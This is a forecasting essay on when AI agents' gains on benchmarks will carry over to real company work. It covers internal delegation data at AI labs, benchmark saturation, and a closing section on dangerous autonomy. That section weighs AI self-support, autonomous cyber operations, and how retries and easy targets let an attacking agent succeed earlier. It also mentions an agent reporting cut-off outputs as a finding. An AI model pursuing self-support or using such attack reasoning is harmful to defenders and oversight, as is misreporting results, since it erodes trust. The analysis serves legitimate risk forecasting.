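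The records contain less about research judgment, because researchers rarely delegate the decisions that need it most. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning was still a minimal share of agents' output. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. That may be an early sign of progress on tasks that need new ideas, but the evidence is from interviews about a few selected examples.

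### Different measures at Google and Anthropic

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

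The remaining 12% is not comparable to OpenAI's 46%, because Google counted code changes rather than delegated tasks. Google may also have counted an engineer who gave one instruction along the way the same as one who wrote half the code. The 88% shows that human involvement is still normal, but not how much of it there is or what would have happened without it.

A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This statement and the October report could both be true, though they seem to conflict. AI could be doing much of the work without progress being any faster than before, for instance if each improvement has become harder to find. The lab's use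 of AI may also have changed between the two statements.

Anthropic uses a more generous measure. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. If an agent writes most of a code change but needs one correction, Anthropic could count the agent as leading the task, Google would count the change among the 88%, and OpenAI would not count it as an unaided success.

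Anthropic also weights tasks by human working time, which can make a big difference. If Claude led ten half-hour tasks and a person led one 15-hour task, Claude would have led 91% of the tasks but only 25% of the work. Some of Anthropic's ratings come from Claude itself.

### Naam's comparison

Naam's ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google compare the 80% horizon that benchmark results imply for each company's models with the one on its own staff's tasks. Naam also uses this method to put the leading models' horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These larger ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the rough estimate of 16 minutes from OpenAI's two bands is at least consistent with Naam's. But they compare each company's agents with the best model available anywhere,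 so if another company was far ahead at the time, part of the gap would reflect its lead rather than a difference between benchmarks and real work. The ratios of 33 and 41 avoid this problem because they use the same models on both sides.

Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks, and METR says much the same of its own. METR found a gap as large as Naam's for operating a computer through its screen, so a 33-fold gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly. The gap does mean that forecasters can't apply METR's horizon directly to a company's everyday work.

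Naam's claim that the gap is widening is less secure. The calculation that gave an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for October gives 13 minutes for March, seven months earlier, which would be very little progress. Meanwhile, the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months. If METR's slope is used to convert the gains in success within each band, they correspond to a doubling every 4.0 months for the shorter tasks and every 3.3 months for the longer ones, close to METR's own pace of 3.6. The 80% horizon barely moves because the fitted curve became flatter, and two success rates per month are too few to tell whether that flattening is real.

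### Impossible requests and estimated times

One reply to Naam is that some requests are impossible for any agent, however capable. The agent may lack permission to open a file, or the researcher may have asked for an experiment that can't work. If a fifth of all requests were like this, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. To reach an 80% horizon, even on short tasks, an agent would have to complete every request that was possible.

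If a fifth of the requests in the October data were impossible, removing them would raise the success rates to 57.5% and 44% and lengthen the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. The horizon would be 77 minutes if 30% of requests were impossible, and about four and a half hours if half were. Impossible requests could account for a good part of the gap, but they would have to be extremely common to account for a factor of 33. They also can't make up more than 54% of the two-to-four-hour band, since agents completed the other 46%.

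Benchmarks also contain impossible tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. A fair comparison would have to remove faulty tasks from both the benchmarks and the company records.

A competent colleague who received a vague request might look up last week's results, make a sensible guess or ask a question. If an agent fails because it does none of these things, it has failed at a normal part of the job. Excluding every vague request would remove much of the hidden state that makes company work different from METR's tasks.

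Differences in how METR and OpenAI estimate human time could explain more of the gap than impossible requests do. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, a two-hour task at OpenAI could be a 10-to-36-hour task on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a related study of Codex use by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, estimates how long tasks would take "an experienced human", which could mean a newcomer to the code or someone who already knows it. Correcting for this difference would make the two horizons comparable, but a company that wants to know which of its own staff's tasks agents can take over would still need the shorter one.

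Errors in OpenAI's time estimates would also flatten the success curve, which would exaggerate the gap at 80% in particular.

Differences in grading could support Naam's view. METR (2025) found that agents' code often passes automatic tests but fails human review. If OpenAI's classifier checks for signs that a researcher could use the result, its standard is closer to human review than to automatic tests, and benchmarks are too lenient.

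### How people choose what to delegate

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents between March and October. This could have made the agents' improvement look larger or smaller than it was.

Overall success rates can rise even if agents never improve, because researchers may learn which tasks to delegate. If agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, raising the routine share of delegated tasks from 26% to 72% increases the overall success rate from 23% to 46%, the same rise that OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks. A change in the mix of tasks can also hide improvement. If agents went from completing 50% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones to completing 70% and 30%, and researchers responded by raising the difficult share from 10% to 60%, the overall success rate would stay at 46%.

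Critics of Naam's growth claim rely on the second possibility, which has some evidence behind it. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request worth more than eight hours of human work rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. However, users who make more requests are more likely to include a long one by chance. If one request in a thousand is that long, 1% of users who make ten requests will submit at least one, compared with 9.5% of users who make a hundred. Longer requests also don't by themselves explain slow progress within a band, because OpenAI already separates tasks by length, so tasks of the same length would have to have become harder.

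Researchers also have good reason to delegate tasks that agents will probably fail. If a three-hour task has a 46% chance of success and checking the result takes 20 minutes, delegating it saves about an hour on average, ignoring the cost of running the agent. Delegating that task is worthwhile at any chance of success above 11%. A six-hour task with a 35% chance of success and the same checking time saves about an hour and three quarters. Agents can therefore be very useful even when their success rates are low. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep them.

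Researchers keep for themselves the tasks they don't trust agents with at all, such as deciding what to study next, so agents' success rate on delegated tasks is probably higher than it would be on everything researchers do. The tasks that agents will master last may hardly appear in the records until agents are already fairly good at them.

### What would settle the size of the gap

The most useful data would come from a random sample of all the tasks a company's researchers worked on, whether or not they gave them to an agent. The company would save the files and instructions available at the start of each task, and people would mark the tasks that nobody could have completed from them. Researchers who know the project and skilled newcomers would both do some of the tasks, to show how much of the 33-fold ratio depends on which human completion times are used. METR could then run the same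 models on these tasks and its own, without interventions, and have reviewers judge both sets by the same standard.

The sample should include many tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, because Naam's estimates put the 80% horizon in that range and success rates on longer tasks aren't enough to measure it. To find out whether the gap is growing, the company would also need to give each new model the same saved tasks, so that changes in what researchers delegate don't affect the comparison.

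## How earlier predictions about hard features turned out

Unlike company records, a benchmark gives each new model the same tasks, so it can show whether a feature that was once hard for agents stayed hard. Researchers have built several benchmarks, each around a feature they expected to stay hard. Scores on most of them have not risen slowly, which suggests that a large level gap doesn't reliably predict that agents will become capable late.

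### Games without rules

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs reasoning tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure how well AI copes with unfamiliar settings. It consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the colours mean, what the keys do, which shape it controls or how to win, and has to work these out by trying actions and seeing which cells change. In later levels, the player has to combine what it learned in earlier ones. One game, for example, begins as a maze and then adds guards and moving patrols.

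According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both with half the code of two separate solutions. They kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it the first time they saw it. Most games take a few minutes. The designers expected AI to struggle because, in their view, reasoning models do well only where they know the subject and get exact feedback, and a new game removes the first condition. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

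That figure partly reflects the scoring, which squares an agent's efficiency. An agent that finishes a level in three times as many moves as a capable person scores 11% on it, and the test stops an agent at five times as many, which would score 4%. Early levels also count for less. An agent that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at the slowest pace allowed, would score 0.27%. The launch scores therefore suggest that models rarely got past the first level, and some of the later rise came from fewer wasted moves.

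Scores on ARC-AGI-3 still rose very fast. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% in November, and that users complained about failures. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% on the standard setup, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%.

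A more specific prediction also failed. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more moves than people to learn how the games worked. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

The foundation's older tests use static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-1 was supposed to be hard because the solver had to learn a new rule from so few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, before OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%. ARC-AGI-2 required several rules at once, and Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored only 3% on it in May 2025. By November 2026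 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### What the setup contributed

The gap between 70% and 100% for one model comes from the software around it, which developers call a harness. OpenAI became suspicious of the standard harness in the summer because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in graph theory, but scored 7.8% on games that most people finish in minutes.

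OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what was going wrong. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappeared as well. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.)

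Much of the apparent trouble with unfamiliar games therefore came from agents failing to remember what they had already found out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard setup. Keeping earlier conclusions mattered more than thinking longer about each move. Mouseli and Moayedi had seen a small version of this effect with their locked files, where keeping old reasoning began to help as the runs got longer.

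The model still matters a great deal. With its reasoning retained, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, and a few weeks later Astra scored 99.9% on the private ones, which are harder. Harnesses can also fail to transfer. In tests before the launch, one harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

François Chollet, who designed the tests, objects to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That distinction seems right for forecasting too. A company that uses an agent will switch on its memory, so the standard score understates what the agent can do in unfamiliar situations. A weakness that changing a setting can remove shouldn't count as evidence of a long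 delay.

However, the games cover only a narrow kind of unfamiliarity, and a new employee's first week involves other kinds. Nothing in the games moves while the agent thinks, the same action always has the same effect, and every game has a definite end.

### New ideas in mathematics

Novelty can also mean needing an idea that nobody has had. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems, was supposed to be difficult for this reason, especially the research-level Tier 4. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and OpenAI calls the tier saturated.

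| Test | Feature said to be hard | First score | Latest score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Learning a rule from a few examples | 0% (2020) | 97.5% (July 2026) | about 6 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Combining several new rules | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Unfamiliar setting with no stated rules or goal | 0.5% (March 2026) | 81.2% (late 2026) | about 8 months |
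| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level ideas | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |

Solving an open problem shows that a model can find something new, which a perfect score on FrontierMath doesn't, because each problem's author already knows the answer. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Faisal doesn't report how they divided the work, so we can't tell from the proof how much of the idea was Claude's. But the result makes it hard to maintain that mathematical ideas are beyond AI's reach.

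AI models began finding key ideas for mathematical proofs before they showed sound judgment about which experiment to run next, partly because a proof needs only one successful attempt, while everyday research depends on the quality of a typical attempt. Suppose a model finds the key idea for a proof once in 500 attempts. In 1,500 attempts it has about a 95% chance of finding it at least once, and a proof checker can pick out the attempt that worked. A model that proposed a good experiment once in 500 attempts would be useless, because somebody would have to run hundreds of experiments to find the good one.

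The mathematician who posed the problem has also done some of the judging. A conjecture comes with everything needed to understand it, and a long history of failed attempts is evidence that it is worth solving. In Epoch AI's trial, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low and reported the cut-off answers as a finding, and no problem statement had included a warning to check.

The comparison is also unfair to research judgment. People announce the open problems that AI solves but don't publish lists of the ones it tries and fails to solve, whereas Epoch AI and METR count every attempt. If someone drew open problems at random and gave models one try at each, AI might look much less capable at mathematics.

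### Cotra's forecast

Predictions about task length have also failed. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours. Doubling a little less than twice a year would have brought it to just under 20 hours, and Cotra raised her forecast above that because recent progress looked faster.

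By 5 March Cotra considered this forecast much too low. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, already had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, so the forecast allowed only one more doubling in ten months. Cotra didn't trust the exact figure, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler from precise specifications. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

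Cotra also gave a reason to think that length itself would matter less. A year-long project can nearly always be divided among several people, while an hour of debugging can't, because each step depends on the last. If agents can reliably finish two-week tasks and some of them act as managers, they might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

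METR's November figure of about a working week (40 hours) is at the 80th percentile of her January forecast and well below her March guess. At 3.6 months per doubling, her January median was less than three months behind METR's figure and her March guess is about five months ahead, so neither error is large in calendar time. The comparison is loose because METR has changed its tasks and the year isn't quite over.

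### Naming a weakness

Once researchers publish a test of a weakness, developers know what to work on. OpenAI used ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles to train the version of o3 that did so well on the test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could go further by having a model invent and solve similar puzzles, then training on millions of solutions that a program has confirmed. The paper argues that models had such training for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3's correct use of the puzzles' colour numbering, which nobody had given the model.

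Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in this year's competition after training from scratch. That is far above o3's 3%, though on a different set of puzzles. A model that small is unlikely to be good at unfamiliar problems in general.

The evidence that developers targeted ARC-AGI-3 is circumstantial. When GPT-6 Astra replaced Sol, the standard score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, but both models scored 61 on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, according to TNW. Such a large gain on one test with none on the index looks like the result of targeted work, but the index may not include any task like exploring an unknown game. Epoch AI's WeirdML results, which showed no speed-up on a test that developers have neglected, are also weak evidence for targeted work.

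Identifying a weakness can also help without any training. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring, when both scored under 1%, and found three recurring errors. OpenAI says this analysis prompted it to examine Sol's runs, where it found the two settings.

Forecasters should therefore be wary of assuming that slow progress on a weakness will continue once there is a popular test for it. They should also expect test scores to improve more than the underlying ability.

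### Checking progress

Features can also stop mattering when an agent gains a way to check its work. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program. The agent checks the program's predictions against everything it has seen, corrects the rules wherever a prediction is wrong, and plans its moves in the program before making them in the game. This turns an unfamiliar game into something like an ordinary programming task with tests. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with the harness and 13.33% with the standard setup, using the same model weights.

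The result is impressive, but it makes the system look better than it is because it covers only the public games, which are easier and which a harness's designers can play themselves. Zeng and colleagues also reran every game that scored below 80, using more reasoning effort for Sol, and kept the better score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system whose agents also test guesses about the rules and save the confirmed ones in files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes this score to a combination of many design and training choices, none of them decisive alone.

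Being able to check results is also not enough by itself. The games gave players the same feedback in March, when every model scored under 1%. For scores to rise, the models had to get better at using that feedback, and the harness had to let them remember it. Agents at OpenAI still seldom finish model-serving code unaided, although its speed is easy to measure. And on freelance projects that people have to grade, agents improved about as quickly as on METR's tasks. Easy checking often speeds up progress, but how easily a task can be checked is a poor predictor of whether agents will learn to do it last.

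### A weakness that has lasted

Models still show one predicted weakness, in open-ended work that takes judgment. Looking only at tests that models have since passed would miss it. In March Cotra thought it unlikely that AI would take over AI research within the year, partly because it still seemed worse than people at "research judgment" and creativity. In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and the best results where answers can be verified (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). The mathematics results have since weakened Cotra's point about creativity. But METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and in Epoch AI's November round no model met the employee standard on any task.

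Office errands have lasted a little longer. Rein singled them out in September 2025, and a year later Claude Fable 5.1 still got only 41.7% of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0 entirely right, by Anthropic's count. (The 72.6% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra includes credit for partly finished workflows.)

Neither weakness has lasted long enough to be strong evidence that it will persist. Models stayed at 5% or below on ARC-AGI-1 for four years before o3 passed 75%. Selection bias also affects which predictions can be proved wrong, because a rise from 1% to 100% can appear only where somebody has built a test that is easy to score. Nobody has a March score for research judgment to compare with November's, so that weakness may have been shrinking all along.

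According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If a program can score those ideas, developers will also be able to train agents to produce them. A rapid rise in scores would then be weak evidence of how well agents can write research plans that only an expert can grade.

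## Using task features to forecast dangerous autonomy

Dangerous autonomy is the ability of an AI system to carry out, without human help, long projects that could cause severe harm. To forecast it, we need to know which features make such projects difficult for an agent and whether the agent could avoid them. This section considers automating AI research, running a long cyber operation, and self-support, in which an agent earns money, obtains computing power and keeps itself running without human help. AI research does no harm by itself, but automating it could make other dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.

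### What makes each one hard

The ratings below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Feature | Automating AI research | Long cyber operation | Self-support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Months, though much of the work splits into parts | Days to months, in stages that depend on one another | No end point |
| Hidden state | Moderate: an agent can read the code and logs | High: the target's owner explains nothing | High: customers and suppliers have unstated rules |
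| Timing dependence | Low | Moderate: defenders may react | Moderate: bills fall due and services fail |
| Novelty | New ideas | Unfamiliar settings, but few new ideas | Little of either |
| Missing feedback | High for choosing directions, low for writing code | Low: an agent can usually see whether a step worked | Low for income, high for reputation |
| Irreversible mistakes | Few, apart from wasted computing power | Discovery can end the operation | A closed account or an empty balance can end it |
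| Need for a world model | High | High | Moderate |

In AI research, the worst difficulties come from choosing what to study. Writing and running the experiments has far fewer of them.

Cyber operations give agents good feedback, and agents have improved at them very fast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out a whole attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had solved a harder range, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both solved it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber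 capability demands a response* (2026) warns that such progress changes the risks for every organisation.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what the public versions would do. Failure also matters more on a real network than in a simulation, because it may alert the defenders. But hidden state and an unfamiliar setting didn't stop these models. An agent can learn about a network by exploring it, much as agents in MirrorCode learned about a program by running it.

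In April 2025, AISI's RepliBench separately tested several of the skills an AI would need to support itself, including obtaining resources and keeping copies of a model running. Given ten tries per task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks. Models struggled with identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, so today's models would probably do much better.

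Newer results from the Remote Labor Index give some idea of whether an agent could earn enough to cover its own costs. The index's freelance projects were worth $600 each on average, and Claude Fable 5 matched the professional's work on 15.8% of them. An agent paid only for those would earn about $95 per project attempted, which could exceed its computing bill. But about five in six clients would get work worse than a professional's, and few of them would hire the agent again.

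### How long the delay could be

Take a horizon 40 times shorter on harder tasks, roughly the gap that METR found for some computer-use tasks and Naam found for Google's internal work. If the horizons on easier and harder tasks both double every 3.6 months, the delay is

3.6 × log₂(40) = 3.6 × 5.32 = 19 months

Now let the horizon on the harder tasks grow more slowly. Suppose agents start with a horizon of one working week (40 hours) on ordinary tasks and one hour on the harder ones. The table gives the number of months between reaching each horizon on ordinary tasks and reaching it on the harder ones:

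| Doubling time on the harder tasks | Working week | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 5 months | 27 | 29 | 35 |
| 7.2 months | 38 | 46 | 59 |
| 20 months | 106 | 140 | 199 |

The last row uses the pace that METR found for Tesla's self-driving software, which lengthens the delay from a year and a half to between 9 and 17 years. Whether agents are 20 or 40 times worse at real work changes the date by only 3.6 months, but the growth rate on that work, which nobody has measured well, could change it by years.

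The overall pace could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up more of companies' computing budgets. At threefold a year, a 40-fold gap would mean a delay of 40 months. METR's November figures showed no such slowdown.

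These delays apply to a whole project only if it requires the harder work, and otherwise may not matter at all. When the harder work is required, averaging over the features gives too early a date, because agents can't complete the project until they can do every required part.

### From benchmarks to real work

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has tried several ways of allowing for the gap between benchmarks and real work. Its model forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters originally had to choose what horizon on METR's tasks would be enough for this, and to include in that one number any difference between those tasks and everyday engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the required 80% horizon from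 three years to one.

If the doubling time stays constant, that revision brings the date forward by less than six months. If today's 80% horizon is about eight hours, reaching a working year would take eight more doublings, or about 29 months. But the doublings could also get faster. If each took 10% less time than the one before, eight would take 20 or 21 months, and the horizon would grow without limit within three years.

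Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead considered both problems serious in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They didn't know which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how fast the doublings would speed up. They came to prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Their method measures how long uplift minus one takes to double, then extends that trend. For example, if engineers go from 1.5 times to 2 times their original speed in six months, uplift minus one has doubled from 0.5 to 1. Three more doublings at the same rate would take 18 months and make them nine times as fast as they were originally.

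Uplift measurements come from real work, so they already reflect hidden state, vague feedback and everything else that benchmarks leave out. But they often rely on self-reports from staff. In May, METR (2026) judged that a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about risk, partly because earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

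METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen interviews with its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

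The public evidence for this is fairly weak. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR had more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR's team didn't all agree on the conclusion.

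*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell how closely METR looked at research judgment.

METR said that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic therefore seems to have sped up a lot before AI could do the work alone. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Someone who can easily run ten experiments has less need to pick the best one in advance, so speed can partly make up for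 poor judgment as long as there is enough computing power to run them all.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. (Cotra works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report.) Progress depends on better algorithms as well as more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress takes algorithmic progress two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumed that these matter equally:

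rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, a two- to threefold speed-up then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised this to about ten times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In an informal emoji poll, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

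Computing power could still become the bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that a doubling of progress from extra labour rules out the view that labour barely helps without more computing power. But it doesn't rule out a limit that takes effect later. Davidson thought full automation of AI research was closer than before, but said that whether progress would then keep accelerating "could go either way".

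### The November forecasts

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In the most aggressive of their August forecasts, the chance of reaching that pace by November was less than 4%.

The forecasters now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it entirely than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a slowdown in September (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

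Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods depend on METR's assessment or Anthropic's own data and would share any error in them.

How a forecast treats judgment matters most here. One method extrapolates "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, in a straight line and gives a date of July or September 2027. In the median case of the February forecast, AI matches a median researcher's taste by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the models' evaluation designs were useful, or with the weak research that Epoch AI's graders saw, though those tests measured more than taste.

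Greenblatt suspected that agents' judgment improves two or three times more slowly than AI overall. If taste improved that much more slowly than in the straight-line projection, the ten months from November 2026 to September 2027 would become 20 to 30, moving the projected date to between mid-2028 and spring 2029.

The group's earlier scenario has erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and they later raised that estimate to 75%. But by their November calculation, AI's contribution to research speed is five months ahead of the scenario.

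### Whether harm has to wait for judgment

Some people expect missing judgment and hidden state to delay autonomy, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose AI does 80% of a research project ten times faster, while people do the other 20%, which needs judgment, at the old speed. The whole project then goes about 1/(0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only five times faster, and it would not be autonomous because people would still do the other 20%. Agents' record at OpenAI also supports this view, since they still needed help with, or failed at, more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours.

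But by the same arithmetic, a delay in autonomy may offer little protection, because a company could go 3.6 times faster without any improvement in its AI's judgment. Similarly, METR objected in May that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of large acceleration before full automation when it argued that risk was low. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

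An attacker may need the last features even less, because an attacker can often try again. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 10% chance of completing a project of about 500 hours. In 20 independent attempts, it would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent would need a horizon 63 times longer, or about 21 months of progress, to have an 80% chance on a single attempt. Retrying could therefore cancel the whole delay from a 40-fold gap.

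In practice, retries would help less than that. Repeated runs of the same METR task usually either all succeed or all fail, so if the same obstacle protects every target, 20 attempts may be hardly more likely to succeed than one. Failed attempts can also alert defenders, who may be using the same models to find their own weaknesses. Retrying is most useful when an attacker has many different targets and little to lose from a failure.

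An attacker can also choose easy targets. If an agent always fails against 96% of networks and succeeds half the time against the rest, its average success rate is only 2%. But an attacker who can recognise the vulnerable 4% can target only those and succeed half the time. Agents beat AISI's weakly defended range months before its hardest one, and an attacker who only needs a weakly defended network has no reason to wait for agents that can beat the hardest kind.

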